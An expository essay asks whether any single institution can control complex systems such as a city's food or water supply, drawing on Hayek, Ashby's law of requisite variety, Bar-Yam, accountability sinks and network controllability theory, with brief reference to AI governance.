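# Whether any single institution can control a complex socio-technical system

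## What it means for someone to be in charge of a system

A socio-technical system is a set of people, organisations, rules and machines that work only in combination. A railway is one, since a train is of no use without a driver, a timetable and an agreed meaning for a red signal. Food supply, banking, electricity and the internet are others, and each depends on many people and organisations who act independently. Economists, political theorists and researchers in cybernetics, the study of feedback and regulation in machines, organisms and organisations, have long disagreed about whether any single institution can control such a system. Governments face the question when they regulate banks or power grids, and lately when they consider how to govern advanced artificial intelligence.

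In *Who's in Charge?*, a chapter of *The Company of Strangers*, the economist Paul Seabright (2010) tells of an official from the former Soviet Union whose job was to direct bread production in St Petersburg. The official wanted to learn how a market economy worked, and asked Seabright who was in charge of the supply of bread to London. Nobody is, which is strange because millions of Londoners find bread in the shops every morning.

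Londoners find bread in the shops because no step in supplying it requires anyone to know how much the city eats. A shop manager orders bread based on what sold last week. The bakery buys enough flour to fill its orders, and the mill does the same with wheat. If a harvest fails, the price of wheat rises, which gives some buyers a reason to look for another supplier and others a reason to eat potatoes instead. Each person acts on a few local facts and has a reason, usually money, to get them right.

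The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, reports in *Resilience of the food supply chain to disruptions* (2026) that food businesses kept up overall availability through COVID-19, the war in Ukraine and the 2025 cyber-attacks on retailers, in most cases without material government intervention. The auditors credit commercial incentives and firms' ability to switch suppliers quickly. But food price inflation peaked at 19.2% in March 2023, and during the pandemic the government spent £200 million to deliver 4.7 million food boxes to clinically vulnerable people, many of whom could not go out to shop.

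"Nobody" is also a little too strong. The Department for Environment, Food & Rural Affairs (Defra) is the lead department for the security of food supply, so the official could have been given a name. But he would still have had no counterpart, because no one on Defra's Food Supply Chain Resilience team decides how many loaves London gets. The team had the equivalent of 6.5 full-time staff until May 2026 and now has 16.5, while the country's households spend £148 billion a year on food to eat at home.

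Bread supply is also a complex adaptive system, meaning that its many parts change their behaviour in response to one another and to attempts to govern them. Similarly, when a council closes a street, drivers take the next one along, which creates a new problem for the council. Such systems produce emergence, a pattern in the whole that no one in the system intends and that is hard to infer from the parts alone. For example, households can empty the shelves without meaning to if each buys one extra packet of pasta in the same week.

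Coupling is how quickly and unavoidably a change in one part of a system affects others. A shop that takes fresh bread each morning and keeps no spare is tightly coupled to its bakery, so if the van breaks down at five, the shelves are bare at nine. A bag of flour in the kitchen cupboard loosens the coupling because it gives everyone else time to fix the problem. A cascade is a failure that spreads because each failed part overloads or disables the next. NDTV's *UK Food Supply At Risk From War Or Climate Shocks, Report Warns*, an article about a report by Professor Tim Lang, shows how one might start. It says that around 12,000 British supermarkets rely on 131 distribution centres, or roughly 90 shops to a centre. If one centre closed, its shops would turn to the neighbouring centres, and if those had little to spare, they might soon be unable to supply their own shops as well.

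### What control requires

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that people who worry about losing control of AI seldom define control first. The paper defines control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Someone who plans to get rich by winning the lottery is not in control, because nobody wins lotteries reliably without cheating. Humanity does not control the sunrise either, because it happens whatever anyone does.

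The definition requires reaching goals, not commanding every part. A shepherd with a dog controls a flock without controlling each sheep at each moment. A delivery company lets its drivers decide how to drive and unload, but still gets its parcels delivered by shaping their choices with routes, schedules and bonuses. Chin and colleagues count this indirect steering, through constraints and incentives, as control.

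Chin and colleagues also define control formally. Let *f*(*g*, *s*) be "yes" when a system *s* is good enough to reach a plausible goal *g* reliably, where "system" means whatever people, tools and procedures an institution uses to pursue the goal. The institution is in control of *g* if it has some *s* available for which *f*(*g*, *s*) is "yes". An institution can therefore be in control of one goal and not of another, even when one is a sub-goal of the other, so "in charge of the bread supply" is incomplete until someone specifies the goal. A weakness of this definition is that it leaves context, and whoever sets the goal, to decide what counts as plausible and reliable. An institution could pass the test by picking easy goals, so it matters who chose the goal and how demanding it was.

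On this account, an institution must meet four requirements to be in control of a system. These can be tested on an imagined city water supply, run by a single utility that draws on one reservoir and one river.

To be in charge of a water system, a utility must be able to set goals and change them. In an ordinary year, it may aim to supply water without interruption at a given pressure and purity. In a long drought, it cannot meet that goal. If it also cannot drop the goal, perhaps because local politicians refuse to consider rationing, it will keep emptying the reservoir.

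Being in charge also requires a working control loop, the repeated cycle of sensing the state of the system, deciding what to do and intervening. In a water system, engineers check pressure gauges and laboratory samples, decide what to change, and adjust the pumps, valves or chlorine. New readings then show whether the change worked. The loop can break at any point. If a laboratory result arrives two days after people drank the water, even an accurate result is too late to protect them. If the engineers' map of the pipes is wrong, they may shut the wrong valve.

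Even a sound loop fails if the utility has too few responses for the problems it faces. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby formulated this as the law of requisite variety, where variety means the number of distinct states a system can take or distinct responses a controller can make. A utility with a spare borehole, mobile tankers and a link to the next city's network can handle more kinds of disruption than a utility with one pumping station. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. A spare borehole counts toward the utility's capacity on paper, but the utility can't use it on a Sunday if nobody has authority to open it that day.

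Finally, the goals of subordinate parts must align well enough with those of the whole. If the utility pays its repair contractors by the number of leaks they close, they will choose the small, easy ones. Departments can also get in each other's way, as when the pumping team runs its pumps at night to save on electricity but the repair team wants the pipes quiet then for its own work. The utility can tighten the rules, but a district engineer who must ask permission for everything stays well aligned but acts slowly. Wide discretion would let her deal with more surprises and also give her more room to pursue her own aims.

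No utility meets all four requirements perfectly, and Chin and colleagues accept that absolute control does not exist. But Defra falls well short on food. It made resilience a priority in 2025 and has not yet set out how it will achieve this or measure improvement. The government's database of critical infrastructure contains no specific food assets, so its sensing of the food system is poor. The sector is largely unregulated apart from rules on food safety and standards. The National Audit Office finds that Defra has few levers to make food firms more resilient, compared with those available in regulated sectors such as energy and water.

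The food supply does well on alignment because supermarkets have their own reasons to keep shelves full, which is also what the public wants. In ordinary times, this overlap makes most of a controller's work unnecessary. It seems to me the best short explanation of how a city can be fed with nobody in charge of its food supply. The overlap has limits, though. The auditors note that the supply chain has developed to favour efficiency, which keeps costs down but leaves it more vulnerable to disruption. Keeping a warehouse empty for emergencies costs its owner money every year but benefits the public in perhaps one year out of thirty.

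### Directing, bounding and halting

It is useful to distinguish three degrees of control. One is directing, which means choosing the outcome in detail. The official in St Petersburg had that job, and Defra did a little of it during the pandemic when it had food boxes sent to particular people.

Bounding a system means keeping its outcomes within limits and leaving the rest to others. The UK regulates flour this way. The government's guidance *Bread and flour* (2025) explains that from 13 December 2026 most non-wholemeal wheat flour must contain 0.25 milligrams of added folic acid per 100 grams, along with at least 2.1 milligrams of iron and between 300 and 455 milligrams of calcium carbonate. Small mills are exempt. A baker may call a loaf "wholemeal" only if all the flour in it is wholemeal. Local authorities enforce the rules, in most of the UK through improvement notices, and a business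 that ignores a notice commits a crime. The rules don't set how much flour anyone mills, what a loaf costs or who bakes it. Officials can enforce them by having flour samples tested, without forecasting how much bread London will eat.

Halting means stopping an activity. The water utility can halt supply by closing the main when it finds contamination, even if it knows almost nothing about what its customers use the water for. Halting often requires the least knowledge of the three, but it demands reach. A rule that mills must add folic acid achieves most of its purpose if nine mills in ten comply, but a banned activity has not stopped if one mill in ten continues it, and customers may move to that mill. Whoever wants to halt an activity needs either to reach everyone who does it or to hold a choke point, a part of the network through which so much must pass that its holder can restrict the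 rest. They must also be willing to bear the loss, as a government that closed all the bakeries would soon be out of office.

So an institution that can do the hardest of the three cannot necessarily do the others. An institution may be able to halt a system it could never direct, or to bound one it has no practical way to halt.

### Three readings of "no one is in charge"

People who say that no one is in charge of a system may mean that no one could be, whatever powers they had, or only that no one has taken the job or been given the powers to do it. Others may say it because they could act themselves but would rather not. Writers easily shift from one of these claims to another, although different evidence bears on each.

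Repeated failure would support the claim that no one could be in charge of a system, if the authorities that failed had ample powers, good information and a real wish to succeed. So would a proof that the task requires more knowledge or more responses than any authority can have. One clear success would count against the claim, provided that the goal would not have been met anyway and the authority could meet it again. The degree of control also matters. If mills comply with the flour rules, that is evidence against the view that no one could bound the bread supply, but it does not affect the view that no one could direct it.

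Some social theorists hold a very general version of the claim, and a few writers on AI add that humans never had control to lose. Watson and Brezovec (2025), whose work Chin and colleagues discuss, argue that outsiders can perturb a social system but never command it, because the system keeps reproducing itself according to its own logic. They recommend "attunement", which means watching how the system works and intervening in ways it can absorb. Chin and colleagues reply that this is very close to what they mean by control through constraints and incentives, so the dispute is partly about framing. I think the reply works, but if adjusting incentives and watching the result counts as control, the word includes achievements much weaker than what the official in St Petersburg had in mind. Watson and Brezovec's theory also has a problem. If every success by an authority can be redescribed as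 a perturbation that the system happened to accept, no case could count against the theory.

The best evidence that no one happens to be in charge, rather than that no one could be, comes from comparison. The National Audit Office points to other countries whose governments stockpile essential foods, identify critical food infrastructure in law or invest in it directly. It also reports that a national exercise in 2023 found that many plans across government would not be sufficient in a national power outage, and recommended detailed plans for several sectors, including food. Defra is preparing a more basic plan for food because it judged the cost of a full one out of proportion to the risk, not because a full one was impossible. Still, foreign stockpiles show only that governments can take on the job, and Britain has not faced an event that caused its food supply to fail. The claim that no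 one could be in charge would become more plausible if an authority gained the powers to take charge and the outcomes stayed the same, or if the countries with stockpiles fared no better in a comparable shock.

The claim that people are denying a power they actually have needs evidence about particular people and firms. It gains support if they have used the same power before, when it suited them, or if their own records show that they considered acting and knew it would work. A serious attempt that required some sacrifice and failed would count against it, as would evidence that the activity merely moved to a competitor. Often a denial is true of the whole system but false of the speaker's own part in it. A supermarket chain is right to say that it cannot control the nation's food supply, but it would need to explain a claim that it cannot control what happens in its own depots. There is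 little sign of denial at Defra, which accepts its role as lead department, and the auditors found real limitations in its legal powers during emergencies.

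## Theoretical limits on what one authority can know and do

A theoretical argument could show that controlling a system demands more than any single institution can have, which would rule out the reply that a better authority would have succeeded where one failed. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no authority can gather the knowledge it would need to direct an economy. W. Ross Ashby proved in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) that a controller with too few responses must let some disturbances through. Yaneer Bar-Yam argued in *Complexity Rising* (2002) that a strict hierarchy cannot coordinate anything more complex than the person at the top can handle.

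### Hayek on scattered knowledge

Hayek starts with a concession. Anyone who knew every resource, every method of production and everyone's preferences would face only a problem of logic, and economists had already worked out what the solution looks like. His objection is that nobody has ever held all those facts, or could. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. To allocate resources well, an authority needs to know the particular circumstances of time and place, such as which machine stands idle this week and which supplier has stock to spare.
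2. Those facts lie scattered among millions of people, and many of them change from day to day.
3. An authority can collect them only as statistics, which lump together things that differ in location and quality, and it can act only after the figures arrive.
4. So no authority can direct a whole economy as well as the people who hold the knowledge could, provided that those people have some way to fit their decisions together.

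One of Hayek's examples is a shipper who earns a living by filling the empty holds of tramp steamers, cargo ships with no fixed route. The shipper knows that a particular vessel will leave half full on Thursday. A ministry could ask every port to report its spare cargo space, but the total would omit details such as which holds are damp or smell of fish, and many of the ships would have sailed before anyone read it. Later economists add that people cannot put some of what they know into words. A baker may feel that a dough needs more water without being able to explain how she knows. Hayek touches on this when he notes how much people still have to learn in any job after their training, but he puts more weight on change, because a planner could draw up one good plan and keep to it if nothing changed.

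The people on the spot lack knowledge too, since they cannot see the rest of the economy. Hayek's answer is that prices let them adjust to changes elsewhere. When the price of tin rises, a can maker uses less of it without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a profitable new use for the metal.

The conclusion is weaker than it first looks because it is comparative. An authority can direct an economy well without knowing everything, as long as it does better than prices. Prices have faults too, such as leaving out the harm that a smelter's smoke does to its neighbours. Hayek admits that price adjustments are never perfect. He wrote in 1945 that nobody had yet designed an alternative that keeps certain valued features of the existing system, such as people's freedom to choose their own pursuits, but this does not prove that nobody could.

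Hayek also grants that a body of well-chosen experts may hold the best scientific knowledge. The safe limit on chlorine in tap water and the amount of folic acid that millers must add to flour both rest on this kind of knowledge, which does not vary between cities or from one week to the next. His argument therefore applies mainly to directing a system and much less to setting limits on it. A government could halt tin mining without knowing who uses tin, although it would need that knowledge to foresee the damage.

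### Whether faster computers answer Hayek

Hayek was joining an older dispute. In 1920 the economist Ludwig von Mises argued that if the state owned all the factories and machines, nobody would trade them, so they would have no market prices and planners could not tell which of two ways of making something cost less. Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set prices itself and correct them by trial and error, raising a price when there was a shortage and lowering it when there was a surplus. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) recounts Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell's later proposal that computers could plan production in physical units.

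The core arithmetic of such a plan comes from the economist Wassily Leontief. Let *d* list the amount of each good that households want, *x* the total output of each good, and *A* the amount of each good that industry uses to make one unit of every other. Then *x* = *Ax* + *d*, and the planner finds the required output from *x* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*d*, where *I* is the identity matrix. Suppose a unit of steel takes 0.5 units of electricity to make, and a unit of electricity takes 0.2 units of steel. If households want 90 units of electricity and no steel, the planner must order 100 units of electricity, 10 of them for making steel, and 20 units of steel, all for making electricity.

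A computer can solve the same equations for a great many goods, but solving them does not show whether the steelworks really needs 0.5 units of electricity for each unit of steel. If the furnace has aged and now needs 0.75, the steelworks will draw 15 units of electricity and households will get 85. The manager of the steelworks knows about the furnace, but she may have a reason to hide or exaggerate the problem if the planner sets her targets from what she reports.

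Computing power and knowledge are therefore separate obstacles. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), which defends planning, holds that even opponents of planning now accept that computation should not be an issue, but it grants that a planner might still not know what to compute. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) is more cautious about computation, pointing out that an ideal allocation is irrelevant in practice if finding it would take exponential time or an astronomical amount of communication. This limit applies to markets as well. If no computer could find the best allocation in a reasonable time, markets presumably do not find it either, and a planner would only have to match what markets achieve.

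Fernández Salguero compared planners with markets in a simulated economy of 150 sectors and 140 firms. The planner saw demand with some error, solved Leontief's equations and gave priority to essential goods, while the market's firms adjusted output and prices over ten periods. Both were scored on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality and poor quality. Across ten simulated worlds, the combined loss averaged 0.10 for the planner and 0.31 for the market. Fernández Salguero warns against taking this as evidence for planning. The planner had direct access to the matrix *A*, which records how much each sector needs from the others, and the market's firms did not use it. In a representative world, about 41% of sectors had no firms, so the market could hardly have supplied their goods. The simulation cannot test Hayek's argument because it gave the planner much of the knowledge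 that he says a planner would lack.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, model the knowledge problem with a headquarters and two local managers, for example a café chain and the people who run two of its cafés. A café produces nothing without its manager's local knowledge, such as what the neighbourhood likes to eat. If managers cannot pass that knowledge on, the chain does best when they own the cafés, which is a formal version of Hayek's conclusion. Ownership gives managers more reason to learn about their customers, and headquarters could produce nothing with the ovens without the managers' knowledge.

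If AI can record the local knowledge and pass it on, ownership by headquarters is certain to be better in the model when λ > 1 + 3α. Here λ is the factor by which a manager's effort yields more when headquarters directs both cafés together, and α is the fraction of her effort's yield that she could get without headquarters. If α is 0.2, joint direction must raise the yield by more than 60% to guarantee this. If she could achieve nothing without headquarters, any gain from joint direction is enough.

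Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think that AI is already making local knowledge easier to transfer. A shopkeeper might once have known better than any distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's analysts can now find this in sales data. However, sales data do not show what customers would have bought if the shop had stocked it, which a shopkeeper can find out by asking. Their model is also simple, with two managers and no rival firms, so it indicates the direction of AI's effect but not its size.

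The economist Daron Acemoglu, in Khaleej Times' *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, reads Hayek as implying that even an all-powerful language model could not deal with dispersed knowledge, because such knowledge by its nature cannot enter statistics. That reading gives too much weight to the limits of statistics in 1945. A modern database can store a photograph of every cargo hold, when a ministry's table once had a single column for cargo space. Some knowledge would still be missing, since nobody knows whether people will like a new kind of bread until a baker sells some. Better records and faster machines can therefore shrink the planner's disadvantage but not remove it, and it stays largest where people are trying new things or have reasons to misreport.

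### Ashby's law of requisite variety

An authority that knew everything could still fail if it had too few ways to respond. Ashby treats regulation as a game played on a table of outcomes. Chance or an opponent picks a row, which is the disturbance. The controller sees the row and picks a column, which is the response. The cell where they meet is the outcome. Ashby assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so different disturbances lead to different outcomes if the response stays the same. The controller then cannot reduce the number of distinct outcomes below the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

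For example, a water utility might face any of eight possible faults, which reduce the pressure by 0 to 7 units. Its one pump adds 4 units when it is on. The table shows the remaining shortfall, with a minus sign for too much pressure.

| Pressure lost | Shortfall, pump off | Shortfall, pump on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 |
| 1 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 3 | −1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |
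| 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 |

If the engineers leave the pump off for the four smallest losses and turn it on for the rest, the shortfall is always 0, 1, 2 or 3. They cannot get fewer than four distinct outcomes, because each figure appears at most once in each of the table's two columns and so can be the outcome for at most two of the eight losses. With eight pump settings, from 0 to 7 units, the engineers could match every loss exactly and the shortfall would always be 0. The extra settings make this possible but do not guarantee it, because eight badly chosen settings might never match the losses.

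The same result is simpler in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Eight disturbances are 3 bits, because 2³ = 8, and two responses are 1 bit. If *V* is variety in bits, Ashby's law is *V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(responses). So two responses leave at least 3 − 1 = 2 bits, or four outcomes, and eight responses can leave 3 − 3 = 0 bits, or one outcome.

Ashby also proves a version for random events, which shows why a controller needs information as well as responses. Any randomness in the response to a given disturbance adds to the minimum variety of outcomes. Suppose the eight faults are equally likely and the engineers, having no pressure gauge, toss a coin to decide whether to run the pump. The coin adds 1 bit and the pump removes 1 bit, so at least 3 bits remain, as many as without the pump. Hayek's planner has a similar problem when she can give many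 orders but cannot tell which one fits the situation.

Buffers relax the condition. If a water tower evens out small differences, so that losses of 0 and 1 have the same effect, as do losses of 2 and 3 and so on, each outcome appears twice in a column. The bound then falls by another bit, and the pump could reduce the outcomes to as few as two. A full warehouse buffers a supermarket in the same way. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an explanation of Ashby's result, includes such buffering as a constant subtracted from the variety the controller has to deal with.

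Ashby compares his theorem to the fact that four objects can form a square while three cannot. No experiment could refute it, and no invention could overcome it. But concluding that no institution could control an economy requires two further assumptions, both open to question: that the economy's disturbances outnumber any institution's responses, and that the institution's goal is too strict to allow for the excess.

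A controller has to match only the variety that would push the system outside its goal, so keeping a system within bounds can require far fewer responses than directing it. If customers notice nothing until the shortfall goes above 3 units, the utility with one pump and two responses is already doing its job. It needs eight responses only if it has promised an exact pressure. Lowering the standard, which Ashby calls a somewhat trivial solution, may be the most important one for a public authority, because a government that wants people to have enough bread does not need to care which loaf they choose.

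Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, suggests that applying the law to institutions or whole nations is "more art than science". This is a fair objection to counting disturbances, since a bad harvest could count as one or as a thousand, depending on how finely one describes it. Ashby warns that a first count is often too high. He imagines a heated water bath that may face a cold draught, sunshine or a cold object dropped into it. Over 400 such events there are 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences, but a thermostat with three responses can cope with all of them because each event is one of the same three. The number of things that could happen to an economy in a year is therefore weak evidence that nobody could regulate it. Simple rules can handle disturbances that recur, though they may not help with a new kind.

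Ashby concludes that in large systems, a controller with fixed capacity faces an absolute limit on how much control it can exert, however cleverly it reorganises itself. An economist with fixed capacity therefore has to choose which aspects of the economy to regulate and leave the rest alone.

### Bar-Yam on the person at the top

Bar-Yam asks how much coordination can pass through one person. He measures the complexity of a system's behaviour by how much information is needed to describe it at a given level of detail. A Roman legion marching in step had a large effect, but one sentence could describe its behaviour. A factory making Model T Fords took longer to describe because its workers did different jobs that had to fit together.

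Bar-Yam then imagines an idealised hierarchy in which colleagues never deal directly with one another. If two workers need to act together, the request goes up to a shared boss and comes back down as an order. Every effect that one part of the organisation has on another must therefore pass through the words and actions of a human manager, who can take in and give out only so much information. Bar-Yam concludes that the coordinated behaviour of the whole cannot be more complex than the person who controls it. A hierarchy lets a general act on a larger scale than he could alone, but the army's joint manoeuvres cannot be more intricate than he can handle.

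Even in this idealised hierarchy, most coordination need not reach the top. Suppose a delivery company has ten depots. Each depot manager settles 50 scheduling clashes a day among her own drivers. Another 20 clashes a day involve more than one depot and go to the chief executive, who therefore sees 20 of the company's 520. Bar-Yam recognises that lower levels coordinate the smaller parts and that more layers of management help for a while. His limit applies only to coordinating the whole company, once the dealings between its largest divisions become too complex for one person.

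Bar-Yam also says that real organisations do not fit the premise. Drivers phone one another, and departments make arrangements that their bosses never hear about. Once people have such lateral links, a group can behave in more complex ways than any of its members, as a brain does compared with a single neuron. The chief executive can still be in control if her goal is punctual parcels, but not if she wants to choose every driver's route. This is therefore an argument against strict hierarchy, and an institution can organise itself differently. It can also replace the single person at the top of Bar-Yam's model with a committee that has a large staff and good computers. He doubts that a computer program could allocate a country's oil, partly because getting all the data in and out would often be impossible. That may have been a reasonable view in 2002, but unlike the limits of a human brain,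 this obstacle depends on technology.

An authority can also make a system simple enough to handle. Bar-Yam argues that a central controller of a city's food supply would have to reduce it to a few products in a few shops, and would still fail to have the right products available at the right times. He cites the food supply of communist countries as confirmation and thinks the same limit explains why many large corporations have let teams make more decisions. These events fit his theory, but bad incentives or poor information could also have produced them.

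Lateral links also have a limit, because some disturbances require many people to do the same thing at once. Twenty fire crews working separately can put out twenty kitchen fires, but a burning refinery may need all twenty to follow one plan. Ashby's law concerns the number of responses available, and *Multiscale variety in complex systems* (Bar-Yam, 2004) extends it to include the scale of a response and the coordination behind it. Dispersing control can therefore help a system handle small, varied shocks but make it less able to handle large ones.

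### Modules, delegation and standards

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon gave another reason why a controller may face less complexity than one would expect from the number of parts. He called a system nearly decomposable when its parts interact strongly within groups but only weakly between them. Each group behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run the other groups affect it mainly through their overall behaviour. Whoever manages one group can therefore ignore most of what happens inside the others.

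Ashby had made a similar point about a herd of cattle, where the limbs of one cow depend on each other much more closely than one cow depends on another. He also showed how much work independent parts can save. Suppose a machine has 50 dials with 25 settings each, and an engineer wants the one correct combination. There are 25⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10⁷⁰, which is far too many to try. But if each dial affects only its own part of the machine, and she can test each part by itself, she needs at most 50 × 25 = 1,250 trials.

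An authority can control a system module by module only while the links between modules stay weak. When failures cascade among food distribution centres, it can no longer manage each centre separately. An authority that had done so might do well for years and still have no plan for all the centres failing together. A nearly decomposable system can therefore become less decomposable during a crisis, when control matters most.

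An institution can also add capacity by delegating. Ashby argues that sociologists who want to regulate the social and economic world are not limited by their ordinary human abilities, because one regulator can build another with greater capacity than its own. Similarly, a crane driver can lift a heavy weight by moving a small lever because the engine supplies the power. In an institution, the extra capacity comes from staff, contractors or machines that handle cases the head office never sees. The head office then depends on them to serve its goals, and checking that they do uses some of the capacity it gained.

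Common standards reduce the need to pass messages through an intermediary. Because every driver and signaller on a railway attaches the same meaning to a red signal, two people who have never met can coordinate without asking a superior. The authority sets the standard once, and the standard then applies in thousands of situations the authority did not individually foresee. A standard also narrows the range of what people do, which makes their behaviour easier for others to predict.

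Polycentric governance takes delegation further by dividing authority among several overlapping bodies, each with some independence. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that complex systems can be governed this way. Fernández Salguero describes local units as keeping their own knowledge and power to adapt, while higher levels set standards and manage conflicts. A single institution is still in control if the higher level can overrule the local units and reliably reach its goals through them. Otherwise, the system may be well governed without any single institution controlling it.

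### Accountability sinks

Delegating decisions to a rule can leave nobody accountable for the results. The economist Dan Davies discusses this problem in *The Unaccountability Machine*. Reviewing the book for Project Syndicate, the economist Brad DeLong describes Davies's "accountability sinks" as places where things are clearly going wrong but nobody is to blame. The fault lies with an entire system that has no way of detecting or correcting the problem.

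A benefits office might receive 1,000 late forms a month. Some claimants were in hospital, some had moved house and some simply forgot. The office's small staff gets through the forms by stopping payment in every case. The clerk who tells a hospital patient that her money has stopped has no power to restore it. The manager who wrote the rule sees only that his staff dealt with every form on time. By Ashby's law, a single response leaves as many different outcomes as there are kinds of case, if each kind turns out differently under that response. The office has left the claimants to deal with that variety.

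An office with limited staff cannot investigate everything, so it must treat some different cases alike, but it can choose which differences to ignore. If 30 of the 1,000 claimants were in hospital and each case takes 20 minutes to correct, making an exception for them would take 10 hours of work a month. The office would also need a way to find those 30, perhaps a phone line to someone with the power to reverse a decision.

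Being answerable also takes less knowledge than being in control. The manager can answer for his rule without knowing all 1,000 claimants. He could read 20 randomly chosen files a month and put his name on the letters. DeLong reports that Davies recommends strong feedback loops, which amplify the signals an organisation most needs and leave it enough capacity to act on them in time. Davies also wants to revive management cybernetics, the approach the consultant Stafford Beer developed to keep information flowing between those who make decisions and those who live with them. DeLong thinks the book gives little detail about how to do this.

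Comparing similar organisations would help to distinguish what an organisation cannot do from what it chooses not to do. If another benefits office with the same budget and caseload handles its hospital cases and names someone who can reverse a decision, the first office could too. If no office with that budget manages it, whoever set the budget may have made the choice.

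## What the mathematics of networks says about steering them

Ashby's law concerns the number of responses an authority has, but not where it can apply them. Network theorists start by mapping the system, drawing its parts as nodes and the influence of one part on another as an arrow. They then work out how many nodes an outsider must act on directly to move all the rest.

Engineers call a system controllable if some input can move it from any state to any other in a finite time. The standard model is d*x*/d*t* = *Ax* + *Bu*, where *x* is the state of every node, *A* is the strength of every arrow between nodes, *u* is the controller's signals and *B* describes which nodes receive them. The model is linear, so doubling a signal doubles its effect. Liu and Barabási's *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) explains the usual test, which comes from Rudolf Kalman. He showed that a system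 of *N* nodes is controllable if and only if the matrix [*B*, *AB*, *A*²*B*, …, *A*ᴺ⁻¹*B*] has rank *N*. *B* holds the direct effects of the signals, *AB* holds their effects after one arrow, and so on. The matrix has rank *N* when these effects together can move the system in *N* independent directions.

A regulator who only wants to keep a system within bounds rarely needs the power to bring it to any chosen state. A water utility with that power could burst the pipes in one street while leaving the next street dry. The mathematical test for control is also too weak in one respect, because the system only has to reach the chosen state and need not stay there.

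### Counting the nodes that need their own signal

In *Controllability of complex networks* (2011), Liu, Slotine and Barabási proved a formula for the smallest number of driver nodes, which are nodes that each need a separate signal from outside. The number is *N*_D = max{*N* − |*M*\*|, 1}, where |*M*\*| is the size of the network's maximum matching. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose as many arrows as possible, but never two that leave the same node or two that enter the same node. This is a maximum matching.
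2. Mark every node that a chosen arrow enters.
3. Give each unmarked node its own signal. If every node has a mark, one signal is still necessary.

The rule works because a node can pass independent instructions to only one other node. Testing every possible set of drivers in a network of 50 nodes would take about 10¹⁵ trials, but a standard algorithm finds the matching quickly. The controller doesn't need to know how strong the arrows are, because the answer holds for almost any strengths.

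Take a chain of five offices, each of which can influence only the next. All four arrows qualify, so *N*_D = 5 − 4 = 1. A simplified version in hourly steps shows how a signal to the first office can set all five. Suppose that every hour each office passes its number to the next, and the controller gives the first office a new one. To have the offices hold 7, 2, 9, 4 and 1 after five hours, the controller gives the first office 1, then 4, 9, 2 and 7.

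A network in which a boiler sends the same heat to four perfectly insulated rooms also has five nodes and four arrows, but all the arrows leave the boiler, so only one can join the matching and *N*_D = 5 − 1 = 4. The controller must drive the boiler and put a separate heater in three of the rooms. With the boiler alone, it can warm two identical rooms by 3 degrees each, but it cannot warm one by 3 degrees and the other by 4. A connection to every node is not enough to control each one separately. A central bank that sets a single interest rate faces the same limit with its borrowers.

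Liu and Barabási give the general rule behind this example. A network is uncontrollable if signals can't reach every node, or if some group of nodes outnumbers the nodes and signals pointing into it. The boiler is limited because it sends every room the same thing, but a head office that writes a different letter to each of its depots is, in the model's terms, driving the depots directly. The formula therefore counts separate signals, and a single institution can send thousands.

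Liu and colleagues applied the method to 37 real networks, including these:

| Network | Nodes | Links | Share of nodes that are drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene regulation in yeast | 4,441 | 12,873 | 96.5% |
| US corporate ownership | 7,253 | 6,726 | 82.0% |
| Texas power grid | 4,889 | 5,855 | 32.5% |
| Trust among prison inmates | 67 | 182 | 13.4% |
| People in a manufacturing organisation | 77 | 2,228 | 1.3% |

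Sparse networks with unevenly spread links need the most drivers. When the researchers rewired the yeast network but kept each node's number of incoming and outgoing links, the share of nodes that had to be drivers stayed at 96.5%. When they redistributed the same links at random, it fell to 8.3%. For large random networks with many links, the share is roughly e^(−*k*/2), where *k* is the average number of links per node, counting both incoming and outgoing links. This gives about 0.7% for 10 links per node and 0.005% for 20.

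Drivers also tend not to be hubs, the nodes with the most links. A hub usually has many arrows entering it, so one of them is likely to be in the matching. An authority that regulates only the best-connected firms may therefore be able to slow the spread of trouble but struggle to direct the whole industry.

These figures are weak evidence that nobody could direct an economy. To direct the ownership network in full, an authority would need to send separate signals to about 5,900 companies, but tax offices already write to far more companies than that. The authority would have more trouble deciding what to tell each company, which was Hayek's point. At the other end of the table, one signal to one person could in principle put 77 people into any combination of states. Experience of working in organisations suggests that the model has left something out.

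### When one signal is enough

In *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011) object to an assumption behind the count. The model assumes that a node keeps its state until something else changes it, unless the data include an arrow from the node to itself. Most real things drift back towards a resting state by themselves, as a heated room does when it cools or a neuron does when it returns to its resting activity.

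This drift acts as an arrow from a node to itself. No two such arrows share a start or an end, so they form a matching that covers every node, and *N*_D falls to 1. In the heating example, suppose room A loses half its extra warmth every hour and room B loses none. The boiler can now leave A 3 degrees warmer and B 4 degrees warmer by adding 2 degrees to both in each of two hours. A keeps 1 degree from the first hour and gains 2 in the second, while B keeps all 4. Because the rooms retain heat differently, the controller can warm them by different amounts by choosing when to add heat.

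One signal may still need many connections, because it must enter the network at enough points for every other node to lie downstream. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) makes a similar distinction between driver nodes, whose number equals the number of independent signals, and driven nodes, which receive those signals. In a network where every node has an arrow to itself, the matching method can produce one driver signal connected to every node. An authority in that position would need access to everyone even though it sends only one message.

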